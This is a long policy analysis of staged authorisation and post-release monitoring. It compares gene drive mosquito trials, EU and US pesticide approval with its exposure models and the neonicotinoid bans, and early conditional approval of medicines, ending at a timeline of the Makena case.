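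Critics think the process has become too narrow long before that point. Sirinathsinghji (2026) argues in *Driving Harm, Reversing Precaution*, a report for Third World Network, that the pathways-to-harm method requires assessors to build a complete causal chain, with evidence for every link, before they take a danger seriously, which would mean proving harm instead of identifying risk. An unbiased comparison of modified and unmodified mosquitoes might reveal a change nobody had thought to look for. The gene drive also continues to edit DNA in every generation after release, in wild mosquitoes with much more genetic variety than a laboratory colony. Sirinathsinghji traces the method to the makers of modified crops and quotes an early paper by an industry scientist that set out to find the minimum data needed to demonstrate safety.

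Defenders of the method reply that data collected without a hypothesis are hard to interpret, since a modified organism will always differ from an unmodified one in some respect. This is a good reason to limit field surveys, but a weaker reason to limit laboratory work, where broad comparisons are cheaper and take place before any release. The critics' point about who draws the pathways is also strong. If the developer chooses them, it also decides which harms the laboratory will test, which species the field team will count and, as a result, which harms can affect the next decision.

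### A localised drive or an isolated island

If a permit cannot confine a low-threshold drive, developers could confine it by its genetics or by geography. Researchers debated this choice in an exchange of letters in December 2025. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has helped to develop localised drives, argued for genetics in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation* (Esvelt, 2025). In Esvelt's view, releasing a self-propagating drive is deployment, even if researchers call it a trial. Such a drive could eventually affect everyone who lives alongside the species, so critics reasonably ask for all of those people to consent. Nobody can consult millions of people across a continent, and the demand has also delayed localised drives, which need only the agreement of people near the site.

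Esvelt therefore wants to start with designs that become ten or a hundred times more common near the release site and then fade. They could carry the same suppression or antimalarial trait as the final product. Good results would provide evidence and build trust for a later decision on the self-propagating version. Accidental spread from a supposedly confined trial would damage that trust. Esvelt compares such an accident to the death of a patient in a gene therapy trial, which set that field back by a decade.

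Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Response to "Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation"*, call this fearmongering. They work on a modification drive at the University of California and want to test it on isolated oceanic islands. They argue that localised drives could not eliminate malaria from Africa because they would need repeated releases from expensive mosquito factories, and that a trial of one would not show how the real product behaves. They add that threshold-dependent drives can also spread to neighbouring populations under some conditions. Lanzaro, Campos and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of sites for field trials of genetically engineered mosquitoes*, had rejected a stepwise programme beginning with such drives for similar reasons.

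The two sides disagree about what the first trial is for. A localised drive could show whether the antimalarial trait works in wild mosquitoes and whether a local fall in their numbers affects other species. EFSA's panel suggested considering a related self-limiting strain as an intermediate step for similar reasons. A localised drive could not show how a self-sustaining one spreads over hundreds of kilometres, or whether resistance develops as it spreads. These questions mainly concern whether the product will keep working, so a regulator worried about harm can leave them until later.

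The second disagreement is about escape. Lanzaro and Kormos cite genetic studies showing that mosquitoes on their proposed islands have mixed very little with those on the mainland or even on neighbouring islands. They also argue that a low-threshold drive needs some minimum number of arrivals to take hold. Both points make escape less likely in any given month, but the drive is supposed to persist on the island, so the isolation has to last long after the trial ends. If each arriving mosquito had a 5 per cent chance of starting a new population of carriers, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 50 arrivals would succeed.

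Smuggling is another risk. Lanzaro and Kormos rightly reply that a smuggler could just as easily take a localised drive, but a localised drive would normally fade in the new location.

A trial in Australia has already shown how an island can fail to contain a test organism. In 1995 government scientists were testing rabbit calicivirus, a possible control for wild rabbits, in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off South Australia. The virus escaped and reached the mainland that October, probably on flying insects. It then spread through much of the country's rabbit population before the authorities had decided whether to release it. They approved its use the next year. People later smuggled it into New Zealand, which Esvelt cites as evidence against relying on geography for containment.

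An oceanic island such as São Tomé, more than 200 kilometres from the African mainland, is much better isolated than Wardang, and mosquitoes spread differently from a virus that flies can carry. But Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that ships, aircraft and high-altitude winds could carry mosquitoes from islands, and WHO accepts that nobody can fully guarantee containment there. Isolation also makes a trial less informative, because results from an island that few mosquitoes reach may not predict what happens on a continent. An island trial of a low-threshold drive is safer than a mainland one, but regulators should approve it only if they could accept the consequences of an escape.

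### Releases of mosquitoes without a drive

Developers can also gain experience with modified mosquitoes that have no gene drive. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium, took this approach in Burkina Faso, where it planned to start with sterile males, move to a strain that produces mostly male offspring, and eventually use a gene drive. Connolly and colleagues describe a similar option, in which developers first test parts of a gene drive system that cannot spread beyond the trial area, and move on to a self-sustaining drive only if those tests succeed.

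The first release took place in the village of Bana on 1 July 2019. Franck Yao, who led the field team, describes it in *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The team released about 14,850 marked males, some 6,400 of them modified and sterile and the rest their unmodified siblings. Over 20 days it recaptured 527, or about 3.5 per cent. A model fitted to the recaptures indicated that the modified males survived less well and moved less than their siblings. Monthly collections over the next seven months found no modified mosquitoes.

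The disappearance of a sterile strain is weak evidence about the safety of one that breeds. The release was more useful for its measurements of survival and movement, which modellers need for later forecasts, and as practice in working with regulators and villagers.

The second release had approval from the national biosafety agency, the environmental agency, a health research ethics committee and the villages concerned. On 11 August 2025, researchers released about 16,000 males of the male-bias strain, which carried no gene drive, in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*). On 18 August the authorities ordered the team to stop, and judicial police searched the researchers and sealed their offices and laboratories. On 22 August the government announced that it had ended all of Target Malaria's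 activities in the country. The researchers killed the mosquitoes in their insectary, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

Neither account mentions a monitoring result that prompted the decision, and one week was too short to learn much about the strain. The episode shows that a political decision can end a plan with several scientific decision points, even with every permit in place. It also shows why it matters that a release can be recalled. The government could change its mind because the mosquitoes were few, local and without a drive. If a low-threshold drive had been spreading for a year, the same order would have closed the laboratory and ended the monitoring while the drive continued to spread.

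Brazil has much more experience with modified mosquitoes that have no gene drive. The British company Oxitec has released males of *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, in several Brazilian cities. Its first strain carried a gene that kills most offspring before adulthood. In Jacobina, Oxitec released about 450,000 of these males a week for 27 months, starting in 2013.

*Transgenic Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Transfer Genes into a Natural Population* (Evans and colleagues, 2019) compared the DNA of local mosquitoes before, during and shortly after these releases. Depending on the sample and the criterion, between 10 and 60 per cent of the mosquitoes carried some DNA from the released strain. A few per cent of the strain's offspring were known to survive in the laboratory, so some mixing was to be expected. The dispute was mainly about what the mixing meant. Evans and colleagues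 suggested that it might have produced a more robust population, but did not test this. They found ordinary DNA from the released strain's ancestors, but did not show that the lethal gene persisted. Oxitec objected, some of the co-authors distanced themselves from the paper, and the journal published an expression of concern in 2020.

The finding still matters for monitoring because it showed that even a self-limiting release can leave genetic traces. Brazil's usual methods would not have found them. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James and colleagues, 2018) reports that the country's biosafety commission generally asked applicants to publish information about a release and give questionnaires to users, who could not have seen foreign DNA in a mosquito. The argument over Jacobina might have been shorter if the company and the regulator had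 agreed beforehand how much mixing to expect and how much would matter.

### Guidance and trial plans in late 2026

International rules leave most of these decisions to national regulators. In 2018 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity set precautionary conditions for any release of gene drive organisms, including experimental releases. Members of its Cartagena Protocol agreed in 2022 to prepare guidance on risk assessment, with a focus on mosquitoes. At their 2024 meeting, some countries wanted to endorse the guidance and others only to acknowledge it. They compromised by "welcoming" it, and its use is voluntary.

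Sirinathsinghji reports that an expert affiliated with a leading gene drive project first drafted the mosquito section and did not disclose the connection. After civil society members objected, a co-lead from one of the member countries substantially revised it, adding more about risks and uncertainties. The guidance kept the pathways-to-harm method, although the experts disagreed about it. The mosquito section includes questions about the drive's efficiency and the wild population's genetic variety, but the general sections do not. This omission matters if other gene drive organisms follow.

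Australia has explained what an applicant would face more fully than most countries. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *National Gene Drive Policy Guide* (2025) says that developers must disclose whether the drive will stop after a few generations, since reversibility is central to assessing the risk. They must also prepare a contingency plan and look for unintended effects after release. Because the organism could cross state borders, they may need permission from several governments. The guide creates no new legal requirements, and when it was published nobody had applied to release a gene drive organism in Australia. It notes that there is no single international standard.

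No African trial had a final plan by August 2026. Abram and colleagues report that nobody had therefore yet completed a risk assessment for a specific gene drive mosquito at a specific site. They expect the first releases within a few years, while Connolly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers hoped for trials within five years. Developers and regulators therefore still have time to collect baseline data and agree on limits. They can also still choose between a localised drive and a self-sustaining one, which will determine whether there is a second stage to authorise.

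## Pesticides: exposure models checked against the field

Researchers have tested pesticide forecasts in the field many times, but have not yet tested any gene drive forecast this way. Regulators approve pesticides using calculated concentrations in soil and water, and chemists can measure the actual concentrations.

### How the EU approves a pesticide

EU pesticide approval has two levels. EFSA and national authorities review the active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest, and the Commission and member states decide whether to approve it. Companies then apply to individual countries for permission to sell products containing it.

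Toxicity testing is tiered. Laboratories first expose a few standard species, such as the water flea *Daphnia magna*, to the pesticide. Assessors then divide the harmful concentration by a safety factor to obtain a "regulatory acceptable concentration". If 5 micrograms per litre kills half the water fleas, a safety factor of 100 gives an acceptable concentration of 0.05 micrograms per litre. If a product fails this tier, the company can submit more realistic evidence, such as tests on whole communities in artificial ponds. Regulators may authorise a product only if its predicted concentration does not exceed the acceptable one (Schriever, Jene and colleagues, 2025, *The European regulatory system for plant protection products*).

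For surface water, the predictions come from a set of models called FOCUS, which also has tiers. An invented insecticide with an acceptable level of 0.05 might go through them like this:

| Step | Main assumptions | Predicted peak, micrograms per litre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extreme worst case, still water 30 cm deep | 6 | Fail |
| 2 | Adds region, crop cover and breakdown between applications | 1.2 | Fail |
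| 3 | Ten European landscapes, each with a ditch, pond or stream | 0.2 | Fail |
| 4 | As step 3, with unsprayed or grassy strips beside the water | 0.04 | Pass |

Soil testing follows a similar sequence. If half of a substance remains after 60 days in the laboratory, the company must run at least four outdoor trials, which typically last two years.

Release usually has no such tiers. Once a country authorises a product, farmers can use it on every field of the permitted crops. The label limits the dose per hectare, but no rule limits the total dose across a landscape. *Toward pesticidovigilance* (Milner and Boyd, 2017) cites statistics suggesting that the dose of neonicotinoid insecticides across the British landscape quadrupled between 2000 and 2014. Market demand determined that total, because nobody had worked out how much the environment could tolerate. The next scheduled decision comes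 when the approval expires, generally after 10 to 15 years.

### Predicted and measured concentrations

The FOCUS developers said that the highest prediction from their ten landscapes would cover at least 90 per cent of real situations. *Regulatory FOCUS Surface Water Models Fail to Predict Insecticide Concentrations* (Knäbel, Stehle and colleagues, 2012) tested this claim against 122 insecticide measurements from 22 field studies in Europe, the United States, South Africa and Argentina. For each measurement, the researchers ran the models for every crop and landscape that might apply and kept the highest prediction.

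Measurements in water exceeded the prediction in 23 per cent of cases at step 3 and 31 per cent at step 4. These steps matter most because regulators had relied on them for 24 of the 29 approved insecticides whose assessments were public. Exceeding a prediction does not prove harm, because the safety factor allows for some error. But 6.5 per cent of the step 4 predictions for water were more than ten times too low. For the invented insecticide, an error of that size would mean a real concentration above 0.4, at least eight times the acceptable level.

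Knäbel and colleagues also found no relationship between predicted and measured concentrations at any step. When they replaced the standard assumptions with the actual weather, doses and field sizes, the share of water measurements above the prediction rose to 43 per cent. The cautious assumptions had apparently masked errors in how the models represent runoff. For example, the models release a day's runoff at 2 millimetres an hour, so 16 millimetres takes eight hours to reach the stream. A real cloudburst can deliver much of it sooner, with a higher peak.

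Martin Bach and John Hollis, who had served on a FOCUS working group, replied that only three of the 22 studies were suitable for the comparison. The others came from outside the EU or included pesticide from other sources, such as farmyard drains, roads and buildings. The objection about other sources was harder to answer than the one about location, which Knäbel and colleagues had already addressed by checking the EU measurements separately. They found that 8 of 24 exceeded the step 3 prediction. If the true rate were 10 per cent and the measurements were independent, eight or more of the 24 would exceed the prediction by chance only about once in 600 attempts.

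Knäbel's group published a response to the comment in 2013 and went on to assemble more data. In *Evaluation of Exposure Modelling Strategies* (2016), Knäbel compared the models with much larger sets of European measurements:

| Share of water measurements above the prediction | 2012, insecticides (77) | 2016, insecticides (up to 397) | 2016, fungicides (up to 327) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 per cent | 4 per cent | 0 per cent |
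| Step 2 | 14 per cent | 9 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Step 3 | 23 per cent | 11 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Step 4 | 31 per cent | 20 per cent | 28 per cent |

The models did better on this evidence, and at step 3 the insecticide result was close to the developers' standard. However, many samples probably missed the peaks the models are meant to predict. When Knäbel kept only the highest values from each study, and only insecticide residues that clearly came from farming, the step 3 figures rose to 26 per cent for insecticides and 19 per cent for fungicides. A much simpler model predicted insecticide concentrations better than FOCUS did.

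Insecticide peaks are easy to miss because they follow rain or spraying and soon pass. If a stream has three one-day peaks a year, monthly sampling has about a 10 per cent chance of catching at least one, and weekly sampling about 37 per cent. Sampling whenever it rains heavily would do much better.

Schriever and colleagues defend the models with different figures. All seven authors worked for BASF, Syngenta, Bayer or the German pesticide industry association. They re-examined a survey of 124 German streams, in which the highest measured concentration exceeded the prediction for 13 of 16 substances. Because fewer than 6 per cent of samples exceeded the predictions, they conclude that the predictions cover more than 90 per cent of situations. But counting samples gives little weight to brief peaks of insecticide, which can kill stream insects. Their evidence on soil is stronger. Researchers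 tested 317 European soil samples for 76 pesticides and found that at most three substances exceeded the predictions, and only slightly.

The dispute is partly about what the models should predict. They cover drift, runoff and drainage from correctly treated fields, not spills or sewage. Schriever and colleagues cite an estimate that these other sources supply 65 to 95 per cent of the pesticide load in German rivers. If so, a model could describe runoff correctly and still greatly underestimate what reaches the water. Comparing its predictions with river measurements would be an unfair test of its physics, but a regulator deciding whether to allow wider use needs a forecast of how people will really use the product.

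Bach and Hollis themselves noted as a weakness that the models simulated only a single year. An EFSA working group has since set out to extend the simulations to 20 years of weather.

### Neonicotinoids and bees

The models above predict concentrations in water, but the best-known failure of a pesticide forecast involved bees. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that plants take up and carry in their sap, so a coating on the seed protects the whole seedling. The EU approved three of them, clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid, between 2006 and 2009. Assessors expected buried coated seed to expose bees much less than spraying would, and the traces in pollen and nectar to be too small to harm honeybee colonies.

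In spring 2008, the insecticide clothianidin rubbed off poorly coated maize seed in south-western Germany, and sowing machines blew the dust onto flowering plants. The dust poisoned more than 11,000 honeybee colonies. Germany suspended the seed treatments, and in 2010 the EU required better seed coating and monitoring of honeybees' actual exposure.

Evidence about pollen and nectar took longer to appear. In 2012 Penelope Whitehorn and colleagues fed bumblebee colonies imidacloprid at doses they considered realistic, then let the bees forage outdoors. These colonies produced 85 per cent fewer queens than unexposed ones. Critics replied that bees would seldom take in so much for so long. After EFSA identified high risks and large gaps in the data, the EU banned the three substances from December 2013 on crops that attract bees, such as oilseed rape and sunflowers, but still allowed them on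 sugar beet.

In a later, larger field experiment, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues (2015) compared eight pairs of Swedish oilseed rape fields, with one field in each pair sown with clothianidin-coated seed. Bumblebee colonies near the treated fields grew less. Solitary bees nested at six of the eight untreated fields but at none of the treated ones, while honeybee colonies showed no clear effect. The approval tests had relied on honeybees, which proved a poor guide to the effects on other bees. The same problem arises in water, where Schriever and colleagues acknowledge that *Daphnia* is insensitive to neonicotinoids. EU rules have long required tests on additional species for such insecticides.

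Other results conflicted. Schriever and colleagues cite a large German study, funded by Bayer, that found no harm from clothianidin to any of three bee species. The study compared one treated area with one untreated area, so even with many hives it provided little more than a single comparison. In 2017 Ben Woodcock and colleagues reported an experiment at 33 sites in three countries, in which clothianidin harmed honeybee colonies in Hungary but not in Germany. A first stage of authorisation confined to Germany could therefore have given false reassurance.

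In 2018 EFSA concluded that most outdoor uses posed a risk to bees, and the EU banned all outdoor uses from the end of that year. Even this review had gaps in its exposure estimates. EFSA's *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment for bees* could not assess the risk to honeybees from drinking surface water containing clothianidin, because nobody had agreed on the inputs for the FOCUS models. It rated the risk from puddles as low because the models predicted negligible residues in runoff from buried seed. Experts from member states pointed out that the models leave out residues brought back to the surface by cultivation after harvest.

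The insecticides remained in fields for years after the ban. French researchers found imidacloprid in the nectar of untreated oilseed rape in each of the five years after the 2013 restriction. Several governments also kept issuing emergency permits for neonicotinoids on sugar beet, until the EU's highest court ruled against this in January 2023.

### A proposal to stage the release

A 2018 discussion paper published by Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, proposed a "tiered authorization procedure". Regulators would first approve a new pesticide provisionally, for limited use in selected areas, and monitor those areas broadly over a long period. If no harm appeared, they would gradually expand the area. The monitoring results would also show whether the exposure models were suitable.

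Schriever and colleagues object that such data cannot calibrate a model unless researchers know where the residue came from. Rinsing a sprayer over a drain can produce the same reading as runoff from a field. Other researchers tested 44 of the German streams for traces of wastewater and judged 32 to be affected or probably affected. Schriever and colleagues add that no area is the worst case for every risk, because a soil that lets a pesticide leach quickly into groundwater will not show how the pesticide builds up in soil. They prefer targeted trials, such as one that followed the herbicide terbuthylazine in runoff at four sites for four years.

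The first objection is strong against monitoring old, widely used products, but staging would weaken it. A new substance is absent from the environment before its release. If the permit allowed it on only one crop in one district, railways, gardens and factories could not be the source of any residues. The regulator could require farmers to record every application, which Schriever and colleagues themselves consider essential for a fair comparison, and could have streams sampled above and below each farmyard. Establishing the cause of a decline in wildlife would still be difficult and would require similar areas without the pesticide. Choosing several contrasting districts would help with the second objection but would also increase exposure in the first stage.

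Milner and Boyd proposed a different remedy. Boyd was then chief scientific adviser at Defra, the British environment and farming ministry, and Milner was on secondment there, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They noted that pesticides had no equivalent of medicines' phased trials or post-approval monitoring. Britain's system of pesticide regulation was among the most developed, but it did not systematically measure residues in the environment.

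Milner and Boyd's proposal, which they called "pesticidovigilance", would require manufacturers and growers to monitor use and effects according to designs registered in advance. They thought this might justify bringing back some banned chemicals where a vital crop needed them. They warned that withdrawing a pesticide abruptly can push farmers towards alternatives that are just as harmful.

Schriever and colleagues reply that regulators can already demand monitoring as part of an approval. That power helps when assessors have identified a specific concern, but it leaves the same gap as case-specific monitoring of modified crops. Pesticidovigilance would fill more of that gap, though it would not limit how widely farmers used a product before the results arrived.

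### Conditional registration in the United States

Under US law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can conditionally register a pesticide before the company has supplied all the required data, provided that use in the meantime is unlikely to cause unreasonable harm. For a new active ingredient, registration must also be in the public interest.

In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had no reliable way to track whether companies had submitted the missing studies on time or whether staff had reviewed them. The agency did not know how many conditional registrations it had granted. Staff had applied the "conditional" label to products that did not qualify, and the database did not let them remove it once a company had met its obligations. GAO warned that products could remain on sale for years without the required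 data.

A regulator can also receive the study it asked for and later find it inadequate, as happened with clothianidin. The EPA registered the pesticide conditionally in 2003 and asked for a field study of its effects on whole honeybee colonies. Bayer supplied one, which the agency judged acceptable in 2007. In 2010 EPA scientists re-examined the study, found deficiencies and wrote that another field study was needed. By then farmers had been sowing clothianidin-treated seed for seven years, and sales continued.

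The EPA accepted GAO's recommendations, which included an automated tracking system. When the agency registered the insecticide flubendiamide in 2008, the makers agreed to give up the registration if later data led the EPA to find unreasonable harm. In January 2016 the EPA concluded that the substance was accumulating in water and endangering invertebrates. Bayer refused to withdraw it, arguing that the agency's models overstated the danger and that monitoring had found safe concentrations. The EPA's appeals board upheld the cancellation that July. This clear condition allowed the EPA to cancel the registration within months of its finding, but only after eight years of commercial use, and it did not specify what to do if the model and the monitoring disagreed. Drug regulators face similar problems when companies promise trials and do not finish them.

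### Longer approvals in the EU

The EU is now considering fewer scheduled reviews. Thin (2026), in *X Marks The Spot*, a newsletter critical of the plan, reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed unlimited approvals for most active substances. In September 2026 national governments supported unlimited approvals only for low-risk substances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). Most other approvals would last 15 years at first and 25 on renewal, so an ordinary pesticide could have only one scheduled review in its first 40 years. In November Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026) reported that the European Parliament had postponed its vote until 2027.

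Supporters argue that fewer routine renewals would relieve EFSA's backlog of cases. In September, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts asked the Parliament to pause the reform until after an independent assessment of its effects. In their letter, they cited EFSA's statement that a modest increase in resources could clear the backlog much faster, according to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026). The EESC, the EU's advisory committee for employers, unions and civil society, takes a middle position. Its *Food and feed safety simplification omnibus* recommends giving EFSA the right to call for reassessments of substances with unlimited approval.

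The neonicotinoid case gives each side some support. Regulators imposed the 2013 and 2018 restrictions before the approvals expired, so targeted reassessment can work. But it depended heavily on field research that no approval had required, and Bayer fought the 2013 restriction in court until 2021. Ending the remaining greenhouse uses through expiry took much less effort. The approvals of clothianidin and thiamethoxam lapsed in 2019 after the companies withdrew their renewal applications, and imidacloprid's lapsed in 2020. When an approval has an expiry date, the company must justify continued use, whereas under an unlimited approval the regulator must use whatever monitoring data exist to justify stopping it.

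## Medicines approved early on condition of later trials

Drug regulators, like the American pesticide authorities, sometimes let a company sell a product before it has supplied all the evidence. But by then the company has already tested the drug on people several times, in larger groups each time, and the regulator could have stopped the testing at any point.

### From the first dose to general use

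Companies usually test a medicine in four phases:

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the medicine seem to work, and at what dose? |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Does it do better than a placebo or the existing treatment? |
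| 4 | Patients treated after approval | Is it still safe and useful in ordinary practice? |

In the European Union, each trial needs its own authorisation. In the United States, a company submits its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can block or halt a trial. Up to phase 3, this is effectively staged authorisation, and some writers on AI policy want to copy it. After approval, exposure no longer grows in steps. A medicine that 3,000 people have taken may reach a million within a few years. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people cannot exclude a harm that affects 1 person in 2,000, so regulators discover some rare side effects only after licensing.

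Researchers became more cautious about moving from animal tests to the first human trial after a trial in London on 13 March 2006. The German company TeGenero was testing TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, which direct immune responses. Researchers gave it to six healthy young men about ten minutes apart, at 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. The first man complained of a headache about five minutes after the last received the antibody, and all six became critically ill. *TGN1412* attributes this to the rapid release by their T cells of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. All the men survived, some with permanent injuries.

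The monkeys had been a poor model. According to *Living in LALA land*, a history of antibody design, scientists later pointed to differences in how monkey and human cells carry CD28, the antibody's target. The monkeys had also released small amounts of cytokines, which should have made the researchers more careful.

An expert group chaired by Gordon Duff recommended that researchers dose volunteers one after another, with enough time between them to see a reaction. Had the TGN1412 trial done this, it would probably have injured one man instead of six. The precaution works best for fast, common reactions, since a reaction that affects one person in ten has only a one in ten chance of appearing in the first volunteer. It also depends on researchers acting on what they see. In a French trial in January 2016, researchers gave five volunteers another dose the morning after a sixth had gone into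 hospital. The sixth man died, and several of the others fell ill. European guidance has since placed more emphasis on stopping rules set in advance.

### Approval based on a predicted benefit

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, under pressure from patients, many of them with AIDS, who could not wait for long trials. The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcomes patients care about. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

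For cancer drugs, the usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. If tumours shrink in 45 of 100 patients, the company has observed the shrinkage but only predicted that patients will live longer or feel better. The surrogate serves as the pre-release model. After approval, a confirmatory trial tests the prediction, ideally by comparing survival or quality of life between patients who do and don't receive the drug.

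Surrogates are attractive because they save time. Scans can show within months whether tumours have shrunk, but a trial needs about 380 deaths to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a drug cuts the death rate by a quarter. If 600 patients joined on the same day and typically lived 18 months on the old treatment, the 380th death would come about two and a half years later, and recruiting the patients would take more time.

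A drug that shrinks tumours may not help patients live longer if the tumours soon grow back, or if its side effects shorten as many lives as the shrinkage prolongs. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the assumption that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. Two of these drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when researchers tested them against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

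The European Union has had a similar scheme, conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the medicine and the European Commission grants the authorisation. The scheme covers medicines for serious conditions without good treatments, and the benefit of immediate access must outweigh the risk of having less evidence.

The two schemes differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains that a European conditional authorisation lasts one year, after which the company must renew it. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* points out that drugs with accelerated approval in the United States formally count as fully approved from the start, so they stay on sale until the company withdraws them or the FDA removes them. Neither scheme limits how many patients can receive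 the drug, which a true first stage would do.

### How often the prediction came true

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 American approvals from 2013 to 2017, counting each use of a drug separately. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, covered 166 approvals going back to 1992. For Europe, Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed all 26 cancer medicines given conditional authorisation in those years.

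| | US, approved 2013–2017 | US, approved 1992–2022 | EU, approved 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early approvals | 46 | 166 | 26 |
| Converted to ordinary approval | 29 (63 per cent) | 102 (61 per cent) | 10 (38 per cent) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22 per cent) | 30 (18 per cent) | 2 (8 per cent) |
| Unresolved | 7 (15 per cent) | 34 (20 per cent) | 14 (54 per cent) |

The FDA has converted approvals for some drugs that had not been shown to help patients live longer or better. Liu and colleagues found a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life for only 20 of the 46 approvals, so at least nine of the 29 conversions took place without one. Of the other 26 approvals, 19 had not shown a gain and seven had no results yet. Among all 48 conversions from 2013 to 2023, the FDA based 19 on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies) and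 seven on tumour response. It converted the remaining one despite a negative trial.

In a reply quoted in BioSpace's *AACR*, an FDA spokesperson took a more favourable view, saying that "the overwhelming majority of products have shown clinical benefit in confirmatory trials". The FDA uses a broader definition of benefit. It often accepts a delay in tumour growth, while Liu and colleagues count only longer or better life. A delay can matter to patients, for example if it postpones pain or harsher treatment, but a trial should then be able to show the difference in quality of life. If a confirmatory trial measures another surrogate, whether patients will live longer or better is still a prediction.

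A trial can also miss a real benefit. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which narrows the difference in survival. Some of the 19 approvals without a demonstrated benefit may therefore be for drugs that work. But the surrogate was supposed to make benefit reasonably likely, and trials showed a benefit for 20 of the 39 approvals with results.

Many confirmatory trials also study different patients from those the early approval covered. *Flexible and Expedited Regulatory Review Processes for Innovative Medicines* cites Nagai, who found this for 11 of 43 approvals for solid tumours and 18 of 38 for blood cancers. Liu and colleagues found that 30 of 48 conversions to regular approval were for a different use, often an earlier stage of treatment. People with early disease are more practical to study because they live long enough to take part,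 and they may have more to gain. But success in newly diagnosed patients is only indirect evidence that a drug helps people who have already tried three others.

In the long American series, the median time from early approval was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs that prolonged survival in their confirmatory trials converted sooner, after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. A long delay is therefore a mild warning about a drug, though many treatments for slow-growing cancers take longer to convert because patients live longer.

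The European figures look worse partly because the approvals are more recent. Of the 14 medicines still unresolved in March 2025, four had passed their final deadline without conversion, and the other ten had obligations that were not yet due. The regulator had given those ten long deadlines from the start. For larotrectinib, which treats tumours with a particular gene fusion, the last deadline falls seven and a half years after authorisation.

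The evidence behind the European authorisations was also thin. Of 28 main studies, 26 had no comparison group, and the median study measured efficacy in about 100 patients. With that many patients, a measured response rate of 45 per cent could mean a true rate of 35 to 55 per cent. Eighteen of the medicines could be scored on a scale that European cancer specialists use to rate treatments, and only three of those showed substantial benefit at the time of authorisation.

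These schemes also cover only some of the approvals that rest on surrogates. According to *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, most approvals of adult cancer drugs in the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug's uses based on surrogate results. With an accelerated approval, doctors can at least see from the label that the benefit is a prediction, and the FDA has grounds to insist on a test.

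### What patients gained by not waiting

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how accelerated approval affected Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of them received cancer drugs for uses that had only accelerated approval at the time. The paper compared their expected survival with that of similar patients who waited for regular approval.

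Early access gained these patients about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of this gain. About 45 per cent of patients received a drug for a use in which it prolonged survival, and 17 per cent received one for a use that the company or the FDA later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra 20.1 billion dollars, or about 263,000 dollars for each year of life gained.

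These figures support early approval as a whole more strongly than they support most individual approvals. Patients would have lost many years of life if a regulator had refused every drug until its confirmatory trial was complete, but most of that loss would have come from delaying three approvals. Regulators can't identify such drugs perfectly in advance, but early results give some guidance. In Tibau and colleagues' series, confirmatory trials took longer for drugs that specialists would have rated as offering little benefit at approval. The FDA could approve drugs quickly when their effect on the surrogate is large and ask for more evidence when it is small.

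### Makena

Withdrawal is the hardest part of these schemes to enforce, as the history of Makena shows. Makena is a hormone injection that doctors gave to pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it based on a trial of 463 women, in which 37 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent on a placebo. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Commissioner and Chief Scientist to Withdraw Approval of Makena* explains that the FDA treated the date of birth as an intermediate endpoint because it did not directly measure the babies' health. The FDA required a second trial to confirm that the babies benefited.

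| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | The confirmatory trial begins |
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| March 2019 | The company reports that the trial has failed |
| October 2019 | The FDA's outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
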